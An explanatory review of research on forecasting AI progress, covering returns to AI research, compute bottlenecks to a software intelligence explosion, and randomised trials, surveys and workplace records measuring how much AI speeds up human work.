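Patel and Han estimate a yearly rate about half that of Ho and colleagues, and give several reasons for the difference. Some inventions help only in large models or keep large training runs from failing, and small experiments show little of either benefit. The results also depend on the choice of training text and test. Models trained on the Pile, a varied collection that includes medical papers and computer code, did much worse than those trained on the simpler web text of 2019, probably because the test questions were in ordinary English prose. Patel and Han also didn't test training text written by AI, which laboratories now use widely.

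Careful data selection may matter less for large models, which can absorb more useless text than small ones and may need the quantity. Testing this would require training the same grid of recipes and datasets at several larger sizes. Four runs at each size, combining the oldest and newest recipes with the oldest and newest data, would be enough for a first answer.

Better data may be easier to find by trial and error, which matters for the speed of an intelligence explosion. Patel and Han cite Ryan Greenblatt, who suggests that automated researchers could test many datasets by training a model on each.

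### Predicting one ability from others

Analysts can predict what models can do without knowing why the models improved. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, made such predictions from about 100 public models without training any. A normal scaling law describes one family of models trained in the same way, and most families have only three to five sizes. The researchers combined families to get many more data points.

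"Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance" first collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on eight standard benchmarks, covering knowledge, mathematics, programming and other skills. Models that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on the rest. A single weighted average of the scores accounted for nearly 80% of the differences between models, and three such averages accounted for about 97%. The first average measured a kind of general ability, while the other two emphasised reasoning and programming.

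Within a model family, general ability rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of training compute, but the same compute produced different levels of ability in different families. Ruan and colleagues assumed that a model's three averages were enough to predict its score on a harder task, without knowing its family. They fitted an S-shaped curve relating the averages to scores on that task.

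The researchers tested their predictions by fitting the curves to weaker models and comparing them with the results of stronger ones. They report that models weaker than GPT-3.5 were enough to predict precisely how well GPT-4 would do as an agent, meaning a system that carries out tasks in several steps. They could also predict some abilities that seem to appear suddenly in larger models, using only models smaller than a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. When they fitted the curve to many models, the sudden jump became a smooth rise. They also published their fitted curves in advance so others could test them on later models.

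The GPT-4 prediction used GPT-4's scores on ordinary benchmarks, so it could only be made after the model was trained. Predicting an untrained model's performance also requires extrapolating from compute to ability within its family, and a new training recipe has no earlier models to extrapolate from. Ruan and colleagues accept that engineers choosing a pre-training method still have to train models at different sizes. Their method is more useful to people outside the laboratories, who may be able to predict performance on a new benchmark after testing only 10 to 20 models.

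They also used it to predict how much a model gains from chain-of-thought prompting, in which it is told to write out its reasoning before answering. This part of the study was an experiment, since anyone can give the same model the same question with and without that instruction. The study made this comparison across public models of different sizes. Forecasters can use the same method for any change that they can make to a finished model.

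Later changes in AI have made the method harder to rely on. Ho and Berg estimated in 2025, in work cited by Epoch AI, that early reasoning models gave roughly a tenfold saving of compute on difficult science and mathematics questions. No model in the 2024 records had reasoning training. Ruan and colleagues' approach can treat reasoning models as new families that get more ability from their compute, but the link between ordinary benchmarks and harder tasks may have changed too. Epoch AI also warns that laboratories can train models to do well on benchmarks without improving them as much at other work. Naam's comparison of benchmark projections with real research tasks suggests that the link between benchmarks and such work can be weak. A curve fitted to old models can't show when it has stopped applying, so forecasters need to keep testing new models directly on the harder tasks.

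## Estimating whether AI research would speed itself up

Estimates of *r*, the returns to research, rest on a model that the economist Charles Jones designed for whole economies, with researchers as the main input and productivity as the output. Applied to AI, it takes the form

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *F*^λ / *A*^β.

Here *A* is software efficiency, *F* is research effort and *c* is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress, and β measures how quickly further improvements get harder to find. The ratio λ/β is *r*. If software improves at a steady rate, *F*^λ must grow as fast as *A*^β, so *r* equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort.

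In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson imagine an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, software is twice as efficient and the same chips can run two such researchers. What happens next depends on how many more papers each further doubling takes:

| Doubling of efficiency | AI researchers | Papers needed if the number triples each time | Time | Papers needed if it grows by half each time | Time |
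|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 months | 2 | 2 months |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 months | 3 | 1.5 months |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 months | 4.5 | 1.1 months |

In the first case *r* is about 0.63 and progress slows down. In the second it is about 1.7, and without physical limits efficiency would become infinite after eight months. At an *r* of exactly 1, each doubling takes twice as many papers as the last, but there are twice as many researchers to write them, so it takes the same amount of time.

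Progress can still be fast for a while if *r* is below 1. Eth and Davidson calculate that if the first doubling took a month and *r* was 0.7, efficiency would rise about 30-fold in a little under a year.

### From growth rates to a verdict

The simplest measure of research effort is the number of researchers or papers in a field. Forethought cites Epoch AI estimates that use this measure, with central values for *r* of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.4 for image recognition and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic problem. The range for image recognition is 0.8 to 2.4, which is consistent with either a fizzle or an explosion.

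Ho and Whitfill also counted papers and got central estimates above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. But fields borrow from each other. For example, language models use residual connections, an idea heavily inspired by computer vision, and a count of language papers leaves out the work behind that idea.

They therefore made a second estimate from OpenAI's own inputs between 2022 and 2025. Compute spending grew at a logarithmic rate of 1.3 a year, or 3.7-fold, and staff at 0.85, or 2.3-fold. They gave compute a weight of 0.67 and staff 0.33, based on a guess at each input's share of research spending. In a competitive market, these shares should match how much each input contributes. The formula is then

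*r* = *g*A / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) = *g*A / 1.15,

where *g*A is the natural logarithm of the yearly improvement in software efficiency. Ho and Whitfill used threefold progress, but the formula also works for the higher estimates:

| Software progress a year | *g*A | *r* | *r* with compute fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.10 | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| 3.5-fold | 1.25 | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| 10-fold | 2.30 | 2.00 | 0.67 |

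The last column applies to a software intelligence explosion, in which the amount of thinking grows but compute does not. In the past, OpenAI's staff and compute both grew. If thinking has a weight of one third in research effort, doubling it raises that effort by only 26%, a third of a doubling in logarithmic terms. Ho and Whitfill therefore multiply their estimates by one third, which puts them all below 1.

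This adjustment doesn't settle the question. Software would have to improve more than 30-fold a year to bring the adjusted *r* up to 1, but that rate is within Ho's 80% interval for yearly progress, which runs from 2-fold to 50-fold. The cut to a third also depends on assuming that the elasticity of substitution between thinking and compute is exactly 1. If it is higher, the unadjusted *r* applies, and if it is lower, fixed compute limits research effort however large *r* is.

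The measured inputs are uncertain as well. OpenAI's staff learn from academic research, where people and compute have probably grown more slowly. If the combined effort grew only 2.5-fold a year, for example, threefold progress would imply an *r* of 1.2 instead of 0.95. The formula also assumes steady progress, so it underestimates *r* if progress was speeding up in those years, perhaps because of reasoning models.

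Ho and Whitfill have doubts about the model itself, partly because Jones wrote it for inputs and outputs that grow by a few per cent a year, whereas an intelligence explosion would multiply research effort by orders of magnitude within a few years. Most versions also treat an improvement in AI's capability as an increase in its quantity, though infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would arguably achieve little. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models capability and quantity separately. Better software both increases the amount of AI research each chip supplies and shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do. But this model leaves out limits on experimental compute, so it can't show whether they would prevent an explosion.

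### How far thinking can replace experiments

Economists often describe how two inputs combine with a formula that keeps the elasticity of substitution constant. With equal weights, it is

output = (0.5 × *L*^ρ + 0.5 × *K*^ρ)^(1/ρ).

Here *L* is thinking, *K* is experimental compute, and both equal 1 today. The elasticity is 1/(1 − ρ), so a ρ of −0.2 means an elasticity of 0.83. When ρ is negative and thinking grows without limit, *L*^ρ shrinks to zero and output approaches 0.5^(1/ρ). For a ρ of −0.2, that is 32 times today's pace of progress. The formula gives these speed-ups when compute stays fixed:

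| Increase in thinking | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 1,000-fold | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| 100,000-fold | 5.5 | 20 | 316 |
| Without limit | 5.7 | 32 | No limit |

Researchers at Epoch AI pointed out that an elasticity of 0.7, which economists had estimated for American manufacturing, corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. They argued that this value would end a software explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold.

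Davidson replies in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* that manufacturing is a poor guide. In factory studies, the ratio of workers to equipment typically changes by a factor of about two, while an intelligence explosion would change the ratio of thinking to compute by several orders of magnitude. The studies also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best.

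He adds that inputs replace each other more easily in the long run. A factory that suddenly has twice as many workers may have nothing for the extra workers to do until it reorganises. Fast-thinking AIs might reorganise a laboratory in days or weeks, and they could choose whichever kind of research needed the least compute. In the extreme, infinitely many AIs could do a neural network's arithmetic themselves instead of running the experiment, although those AIs would need chips of their own.

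Davidson thinks ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0, largely because he finds the low speed limits implied by more negative values implausible, a judgement informed by conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with abundant thinking. He expects the difference between −0.2 and 0 to matter little until thinking has increased by several orders of magnitude. This holds for a tenfold increase, but after a 1,000-fold increase research is already three times as fast with ρ at 0 as with ρ at −0.2.

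One commenter objected that the formula is symmetric. If unlimited thinking with fixed compute can speed up research only about sixfold, then unlimited compute with fixed thinking can also speed it up at most about sixfold. The compute available for AI experiments had grown by around eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, and human labour by only three or four. If the two replaced each other as poorly as in manufacturing, extra compute should have become almost useless, but laboratories still wanted more. Davidson accepted this as a strong objection to low values of ρ.

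He found it less convincing if researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest models. Laboratories may not have been able to run many more of these as their compute grew, because the largest models grew too. Davidson had argued that the world could run fewer such experiments than ten years earlier, yet progress had not slowed. But another commenter pointed out that an individual laboratory might still run as many as before, because if it spends a hundred times as much on each flagship model, it can also spend a hundred times as much on each experiment.

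Davidson tentatively gave a 10% to 40% chance that a software explosion would happen despite limited compute. A software explosion here means that effective training compute increases at least 100,000-fold in less than a year without new hardware.

### One set of records, two elasticities

In the same discussion, a commenter suggested estimating the elasticity from how strongly laboratories respond to prices. Compute has become far cheaper relative to researchers' wages, so laboratories would use more of it per person even if it were a fairly poor substitute for thinking. If the price of compute halves relative to wages, the elasticity is 1 if a laboratory doubles its compute per researcher and 2 if it quadruples it.

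Whitfill and Wu applied this idea to the four laboratories' records. They took staff numbers from a business database, wages from financial statements and job advertisements, and compute prices from the cost of renting chips. One version of their model combines thinking with compute, and the other combines it with experiments near the size of the largest models. They estimated the elasticity for each version and then repeated the calculation with different data:

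| Data | Thinking and compute | Thinking and frontier-sized experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

An elasticity can't be negative in this model, but the estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, more thinking achieves nothing without more frontier-sized experiments. Whitfill and Wu describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar, but one check gives an estimate of 0.89, which is below 1 and so implies that thinking and compute are complements. That estimate is imprecise enough that the true value could be on either side of 1.

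The two versions disagree because they use different prices. One uses the price of a fixed amount of compute, which became much cheaper relative to wages. Laboratories spent a growing share of their money on compute, as they would if it could easily replace labour. The other uses the price of an experiment near the size of the largest models, which became more expensive because those models grew so quickly. With that price, the same growing share suggests that laboratories couldn't do without these experiments.

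The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu note that adding the size of training runs to the calculation completely changed the result, which shouldn't have happened if only the amount of compute mattered. This favours the version that counts frontier-sized experiments. But the estimate for that version depends more heavily than the other on a weak assumption. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they took a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every laboratory and year. In effect, this assumes that the number of frontier-sized experiments a laboratory could run never changed.

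An error in the ratio would matter only if the factor changed from year to year, and Davidson suspects that laboratories have expanded their largest runs faster than their total compute. Even the 2024 figure is in doubt. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year and experiments used the other 90%.

Whitfill and Wu tried to remove confounding by using local wages, which affect what a laboratory pays its staff but shouldn't directly affect how its research works. This changed the two estimates to 2.77 and 0.13. The method can correct for a hidden factor that raises both wages and compute use, but it can't show whether a laboratory needs compute in general or frontier-sized experiments in particular.

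That choice also determines whether a low elasticity would prevent an explosion. If doubling software efficiency doubles both the number of useful experiments and the number of AI researchers, research effort doubles too, whatever the elasticity. But this doesn't hold if experiments have to grow in size with the largest model to remain useful.

### Fifteen per cent a point

Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, try to avoid this problem by asking how much research effort increases when AI gets better. They measure AI's ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Self-sustaining acceleration then requires

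returns to research × gain in research effort per index point × index points gained from software > 1.

They set the returns to research at 1, because software efficiency and research inputs had both been growing about threefold a year. They estimate the last term at 6.5 from the link between training compute and index scores, so doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must at least double research effort, which works out at about 15% per point, the reciprocal of 6.5.

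Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so the threshold would be met if switching to the newer model made Anthropic's research 15% more productive. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated the actual effect from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Meeting the threshold would have required a nearly twelvefold gain.

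They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also describes engineers' productivity, and engineers are only one input into research. The survey accompanied a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, so even the 16 points are only an approximate match. All this suggests the true average was below 9%. But an average over 16 points can hide a stronger effect at the end, and Cunningham and colleagues believe the effect has been growing.

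The threshold is also uncertain. If software improves tenfold a year instead of threefold, the returns to research rise to 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%. The 9% estimate would then imply that the loop was already sustaining itself. If engineers had become only twice as productive, the estimate would be about 4%, below either threshold. The threshold would be higher if research inputs are now growing faster than threefold a year, because the same rate of software progress would then imply lower returns. That is possible, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

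The calculation also assumes that better algorithms raise capabilities as much as the equivalent increase in compute would. Cunningham and colleagues warn that this assumption may fail if algorithms work better at large scale. In an extreme version of their model, capabilities eventually stop improving if compute stays fixed, however good the algorithms become.

### What better evidence would take

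Better records would be enough to settle some of these disagreements. Cunningham and colleagues ask laboratories to publish how much compute they used to train models after 2024, how many of their staff are researchers, and how they divide research spending between people, data, experiments and running AI agents. Outsiders have no figures for the last of these. Laboratories already hold most of this information, so publishing it would take far less effort than a new experiment. The published figures would improve the estimate of *r* and show whether the ratio of research to training compute stayed constant.

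Fuller records still might not separate the effect of compute from the effect of experiment size, because laboratories expanded both together. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they improve the software. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomising both labour and compute. To find out whether frontier-sized experiments are necessary, a laboratory could also give teams the same budget but ask them to improve models of different sizes. If teams working on larger models made less progress, that would support the version in which experiments have to grow with the largest model.

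This would be expensive with human researchers, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour instead, or asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The survey is cheapest, but managers can't guess accurately enough to distinguish between the disputed elasticities. In the formula with equal weights, doubling the thinking raises output by 41% if the elasticity is 1 and by 38% if it is 0.7, as in manufacturing. A survey could still show whether extra researchers would be almost useless without more compute, as Whitfill and Wu's second estimate implies.

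Even a randomised trial would need very many human teams to detect such a small difference. With AI labour, a laboratory could increase the amount of thinking 1,000-fold, and the predicted speed-ups would be 32-fold and 5-fold. AI agents may have different weaknesses from human researchers, but a software intelligence explosion would depend on AI labour anyway.

METR has done something similar on a small scale. It gave AI agents increasing amounts of money to make a small language model, NanoGPT, train faster. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending. METR estimated from interviews with contributors that human labour cost about $2,500 per 1% improvement, and returns to human labour diminished much more slowly. The agents' curve comes from a single run, so how much the result would vary is largely unknown.

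Ho and Whitfill also want scaling experiments to test whether algorithms developed in small runs work in large ones. A positive result would make compute less of an obstacle, but confirming it for the largest models takes a frontier training run. Past algorithms may also be a poor guide to what researchers would invent with fixed compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large models because they expected compute to keep growing. If they expected it to stay fixed, they might look for ways to get more out of small runs. A laboratory could test this by fixing one team's compute for a year and seeing what the team invents.

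Ho and Whitfill also proposed measuring how much software progress comes from better data. Patel and Han have since done this for small models. Ho and Whitfill thought an explosion might be less likely if much of this progress came from data, but acknowledged that AI could also learn to improve the data.

They don't expect experiments to settle the whole question, partly because researchers might still interpret the results with the wrong model. They also see some use in further observation, such as checking whether advances come mainly from laboratories with the most compute or from the same few researchers.

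A reader of their essay doubted that they needed new experiments, because existing machine-learning research had probably already covered the topic. The reader thought it would be more useful to study what prevents AI from doing research tasks, such as its need for many examples or its difficulty in learning continuously. That would help forecasters judge when AI could take over research, but not whether progress would then accelerate. Existing research includes many scaling experiments and comparisons of algorithms, but it mostly measures how good a method is and leaves out how much faster researchers find good methods when they have more compute or more help.

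## Measuring what AI adds to human work while the models change

Estimating whether AI research will speed itself up requires an estimate of how much AI helps researchers now. The most direct way to measure this is a randomised trial in which people do some of their work with AI and some without it. But a trial can take months, and its participants may be using better models by the time the results come out. Surveys and workplace records can produce results sooner, but their estimates of AI's benefits have mostly been higher than those from trials.

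### Sixteen programmers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that METR ran with 16 programmers, who had on average five years' experience with the large open-source projects they worked on. Each programmer listed tasks that needed doing, such as fixing a bug, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random whether the programmer could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The 246 tasks took two hours on average.

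The programmers had to define the tasks before the draw because AI can change how much work people appear to do. If someone with AI writes longer code, or splits one task into three, a count of lines or tasks will go up even if they achieve nothing more. These changes don't inflate the time taken to finish a fixed task in the same way.

| | Effect of AI on the time taken | A task that takes 100 minutes without AI |
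|---|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% | 61 minutes |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% | 62 minutes |
| Forecast by the programmers | −24% | 76 minutes |
| The programmers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 80 minutes |
| Measured | +19% | 119 minutes |

AI made the programmers slower (confidence interval: 2% to 39% slower). They had done many tasks with and without AI, yet still believed it had saved them time. The measured times were also self-reported, but the programmers recorded them task by task rather than relying on a general impression.

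Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown, partly by studying 143 hours of screen recordings. They found evidence for five and against six, and the rest remained unclear. Many of the factors behind the slowdown were specific to this setting, so the result doesn't show that AI slowed programmers in general. Two earlier trials with artificial tasks found speed-ups of 21% and 56%. But one of those tasks was to write a very basic web server, which probably resembles much of the models' training data.

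### Programmers who won't work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) estimated that AI had cut the original programmers' time by 18% (with an interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase) and the new programmers' time by 4% (from a 15% cut to a 9% increase). METR warned that these figures did not reliably show the effect of current tools, mainly because of who took part and which tasks they submitted.

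More programmers than before refused to join METR's study because they would have had to do half of their tasks without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% told METR that they had held some tasks back. One avoided submitting problems that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

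Randomisation can't correct for choices people make before tasks are randomly assigned. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take 100 minutes without AI. With AI, six of them take 90 minutes each and the other four take 20. AI cuts the total from 1,000 minutes to 620, or by 38%. If the programmer withholds from the trial the four tasks that AI helps with most, the trial will measure a cut of 10%. That is correct for the six submitted tasks, but it understates how much AI helps this programmer overall.

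Other problems probably had a similar effect. Some participants were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If they gave up on the longest ones, working without AI would look quicker than it was. Those who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken, and may have counted time spent on something else while an agent worked. METR thinks its estimates are likely to be a lower bound on how much AI sped these programmers up.

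A guess at how much work the new programmers withheld is enough to calculate an upper bound on how much time AI could save them. Suppose they withheld a quarter of it, measured by the time it would take without AI, and AI could have done that quarter instantly. The remaining three quarters takes 4% less time with AI, so all the work would take 0.75 × 0.96 = 72% as long, a cut of 28%. The quarter is a guess because METR asked how many programmers withheld tasks, not how much work those tasks contained. The calculation also leaves out people who refused to take part, and AI may help them the most.

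The trial data don't establish that the original programmers went from 19% slower with AI to 18% faster in less than a year. The first figure covers all 16 of them, while the second covers only the ten who came back, for a third of the pay. The two intervals also overlap. METR bases its belief that AI was speeding programmers up more by early 2026 largely on conversations with them, and calls its trial data very weak evidence for the size of the change.

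### Eight weeks in a biology laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with practical laboratory work. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, attempted five tasks that together model the sensitive procedure of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to have access to only the internet.

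Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40% with AI and 19% without. The trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds at the rates they observed. A trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 6.6% to 13.2%.

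The researchers learned more from partial progress. In the AI group, 69% of people grew cells, compared with 55% in the other group, and they did so about six days earlier. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI probably helped somewhat, but the data are also compatible with no benefit.

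The sessions ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025, and the paper is dated 18 February 2026. If time horizons double every four months, the software tasks that AI could handle became almost four times as long between the first session and the paper. The AI group also got access to new models during the trial, GPT-5 on day 28 of 39 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. This kept the trial realistic, but the whole group got each model at the same time, so the result averages over old and new models, and we can't tell from it whether the new ones helped more.

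The results for the internet group will take longer to become outdated, because those participants weren't supposed to use AI. Growing cells was easier for beginners than the researchers had expected, and the later tasks were much harder. Anyone planning another trial can use this group's success rates to choose suitable tasks and recruit enough people. In the AI group, the models often gave incorrect DNA sequences, which better models might not do. But both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show how to do things by hand, and adding only biology knowledge to a model wouldn't change that. Hong and colleagues warn against using their estimate as a worst case for the risk from frontier AI.

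### One company's records

Workplace records have a practical advantage over METR's trials, because nobody has to give up AI to produce them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that in June 2025 set out to double the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per engineer within a year. The company's logs covered 802 developers and almost 200,000 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, and recorded when each developer used the main AI tools.

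The average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. Attributing the whole increase to AI would ignore everything else that changed at the company. He and colleagues therefore compared each developer's change in output with the change among coworkers whose use of AI stayed the same, a method called *difference in differences*. For example, if a developer goes from 10 pull requests a month to 15 after starting to use AI, while comparable coworkers go from 10 to 12, the estimated effect is 1.5 / 1.2 = 1.25-fold.

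The answer depended heavily on how they made the comparison:

| Method | Estimated increase |
|---|---|
| April 2026 compared with early 2025 | 2.09-fold |
| Starting to use AI and then using it more, after removing changes common to everyone in each month | 1.46-fold |
| Starting to use AI, after removing changes common to everyone in each month | 1.22-fold |
| Starting to use AI, compared only with developers who hadn't started yet | 1.14-fold or 1.18-fold |

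He and colleagues chose 1.46-fold as their main estimate. It is probably biased upwards, because productive developers also produce more code with AI, so heavy AI use may be partly a result of high output. The last two estimates, which come from different statistical methods, are too imprecise to rule out no effect. He and colleagues think these two estimates are too low, because the methods treat the steep rise in output in early 2026 as a general trend rather than an effect of AI. The researchers are more confident that AI raised output than about how much.

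He and colleagues could not use these records to isolate the effect of new models. Three important Claude models came out during the study, and output seemed to jump after each one. As a check, the researchers added an imaginary release in August 2025, a month without a real one, and it appeared to raise output as much as the real releases. Developers were using AI more and more throughout this period, and the records couldn't separate the effect of this growing use from that of improvements in the models.

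The number of pull requests is also only a rough measure of useful work. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers weren't splitting their work into smaller pieces to meet the company's target. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase in the number of pull requests. However, the share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%, and the company's target didn't measure this shift. Developers reversed changes at about the same rate as before, but that rate wouldn't reveal every fault.

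Writing more code also doesn't increase software releases by the same proportion. By Amdahl's law, if coding takes 40% of the time to release a feature, and testing, approval and other work take the rest, tripling coding speed speeds up releases by only 36%. Using pull requests to measure AI's effect on finished products is therefore likely to exaggerate it.

The results of He and colleagues may still be compatible with METR's first trial, in which Becker and colleagues studied programmers working on large, mature projects. Output rose by 44% in code collections created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. The company also had unusually good conditions for AI, with no limits on developers' use of the tools, so He and colleagues consider their estimates an upper bound rather than an industry average.

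### Asking people how much AI helps

Surveys are even cheaper to run. From February to April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including programmers, researchers and managers. The median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast. But when METR asked in three different ways how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times.

AI can increase people's speed more than the value of their work, because they use it for things they wouldn't otherwise have bothered to do. Suppose a researcher used to do 40 hours of important work a week. With AI, she does the same work and also builds charts and tools that would have taken another 80 hours by hand but are worth only a quarter as much per hour. She now does three times as much work, but its value is equal to 40 + 20 = 60 hours of important work, or 1.5 times what it was. A forecaster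 who assumes that her contribution to research also tripled will overestimate it.

METR's question about value avoids that error, but people can still misjudge what they would have achieved without AI. METR examined seven people who had answered tenfold or more to at least two of its value questions. It could find public results of the work for two of them, and was confident that both were exaggerating. METR's own staff reported lower gains than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, which would also bias the results upwards if enthusiasts were more likely to respond.

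Hong and colleagues also asked participants how helpful AI was. Between weeks two and eight, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. People can therefore overestimate how much AI helps with a task without having used it for that task.

To estimate whether AI progress sustains itself, Cunningham and colleagues used a fourfold gain reported by Anthropic's staff. METR describes the survey as a poll of 130 people on Slack, a workplace messaging service. METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys think about how long their current tasks would have taken without AI, including tasks they would never have done without it, which would bias the figure upwards.

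Conversation logs can replace people's memories but may have the same bias. METR (2026) used logs from seven of its technical staff to estimate how much time they saved on tasks done with Claude Code, a programming agent. The estimates ranged from 1.5-fold to 13-fold. The author calls these a soft upper bound and believes the true increase in productivity was much lower. The logs contain only tasks for which people chose to use the agent, which are likely to be the ones it is good at.

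Anthropic estimated that AI did 26% of the company's research and development in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision. This estimate has a different weakness, because Anthropic's own models made the ratings. They may overrate work by similar models, and if Anthropic replaces the rating model, the figure could change even if the work doesn't. Anthropic could check for both problems by having people rate a random sample without knowing who led each project.

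Even a correct figure for the share of projects AI leads wouldn't show how much faster research is going. Suppose people lead 74 projects, as they did before, and AI leads another 26, or 26% of the total. Research output has grown by 35% if AI's projects are as valuable as the others, but not at all if nobody needed them.

### What laboratories could record

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures of how far AI has automated AI research and of the consequences. Five are experimental, and the other nine rely on surveys or on records that laboratories have or could collect.

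| Type | Example | Needs an experiment? | Limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental | How well people, AI and mixed teams do the same research tasks | Yes | People's skills vary, so trials from different years are hard to compare |
| Survey | How much staff think AI helps them | No | People misjudge their own productivity |
| Operational | How researchers divide their time, according to tracking software | No | Their time may shift because the company's priorities have changed |
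| Organisational | The number of researchers in each team | No | Funding and the job market also affect hiring |

One of the experimental measures, the yearly rate of algorithmic progress, can sometimes be estimated without new experiments. Chan and colleagues note that even incomplete estimates from existing training runs and tests could be useful.

Records are enough to show how much AI a laboratory uses, what permissions it gives AI systems, and how it divides its compute. They are much less useful for showing what would have happened without AI. For example, a rising headcount is weak evidence against automation. A laboratory might need fewer researchers if AI did part of their work, but it might also hire more, because each researcher may become more valuable until AI can do all of the work.

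Chan and colleagues recommend combining measures to offset the weaknesses of each. One of their operational measures is the share of AI output that turns out to have defects, broken down by how carefully people checked it. If the company that He and colleagues studied had recorded this alongside its pull requests, it would have known more about what it lost when human review became less common.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for RAND, also recommend using many imperfect indicators. They argue that annual assessments will be too slow if AI advances quickly, and that laboratories should track how much AI speeds up their own research. Combining indicators works best when their errors differ. A staff survey, a log of tasks people chose to give to AI and a count of pull requests could agree because all three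 are biased upward, so a forecaster would still need an occasional experiment to measure the bias.

### Trials that can keep up

The delays in these studies have less to do with randomisation than one might expect:

| Study | Type | Last data | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues | Randomised trial | June 2025 | July 2025 |
| Hong and colleagues | Randomised trial | August 2025 | February 2026 |
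| METR's survey | Survey | April 2026 | May 2026 |
| He and colleagues | Workplace records | April 2026 | July 2026 |

Becker and colleagues took about as long to publish after collecting their data as METR did after its survey. The RECOVERY trial produced results on covid-19 treatments within about three months of starting. Trials of AI can be just as quick if the tasks are short and researchers prepare the analysis in advance. People's reluctance to work without AI is a harder problem, because it will probably grow as AI improves.

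METR is considering shorter, more intensive trials, possibly with higher pay. It could also give everyone the same fixed tasks, which would stop people from withholding the ones they would rather do with AI. Or it could assign each person, rather than each task, to work with or without AI, but then even more people might refuse to take part, and the results would be less precise.

METR has also suggested asking people how much money they would accept to give up AI for a month, and then taking it away from some of them. If researchers chose those people by lottery, they could compare them with the people who kept access, as in any other trial. They would also learn how much they needed to pay the people most reluctant to take part.

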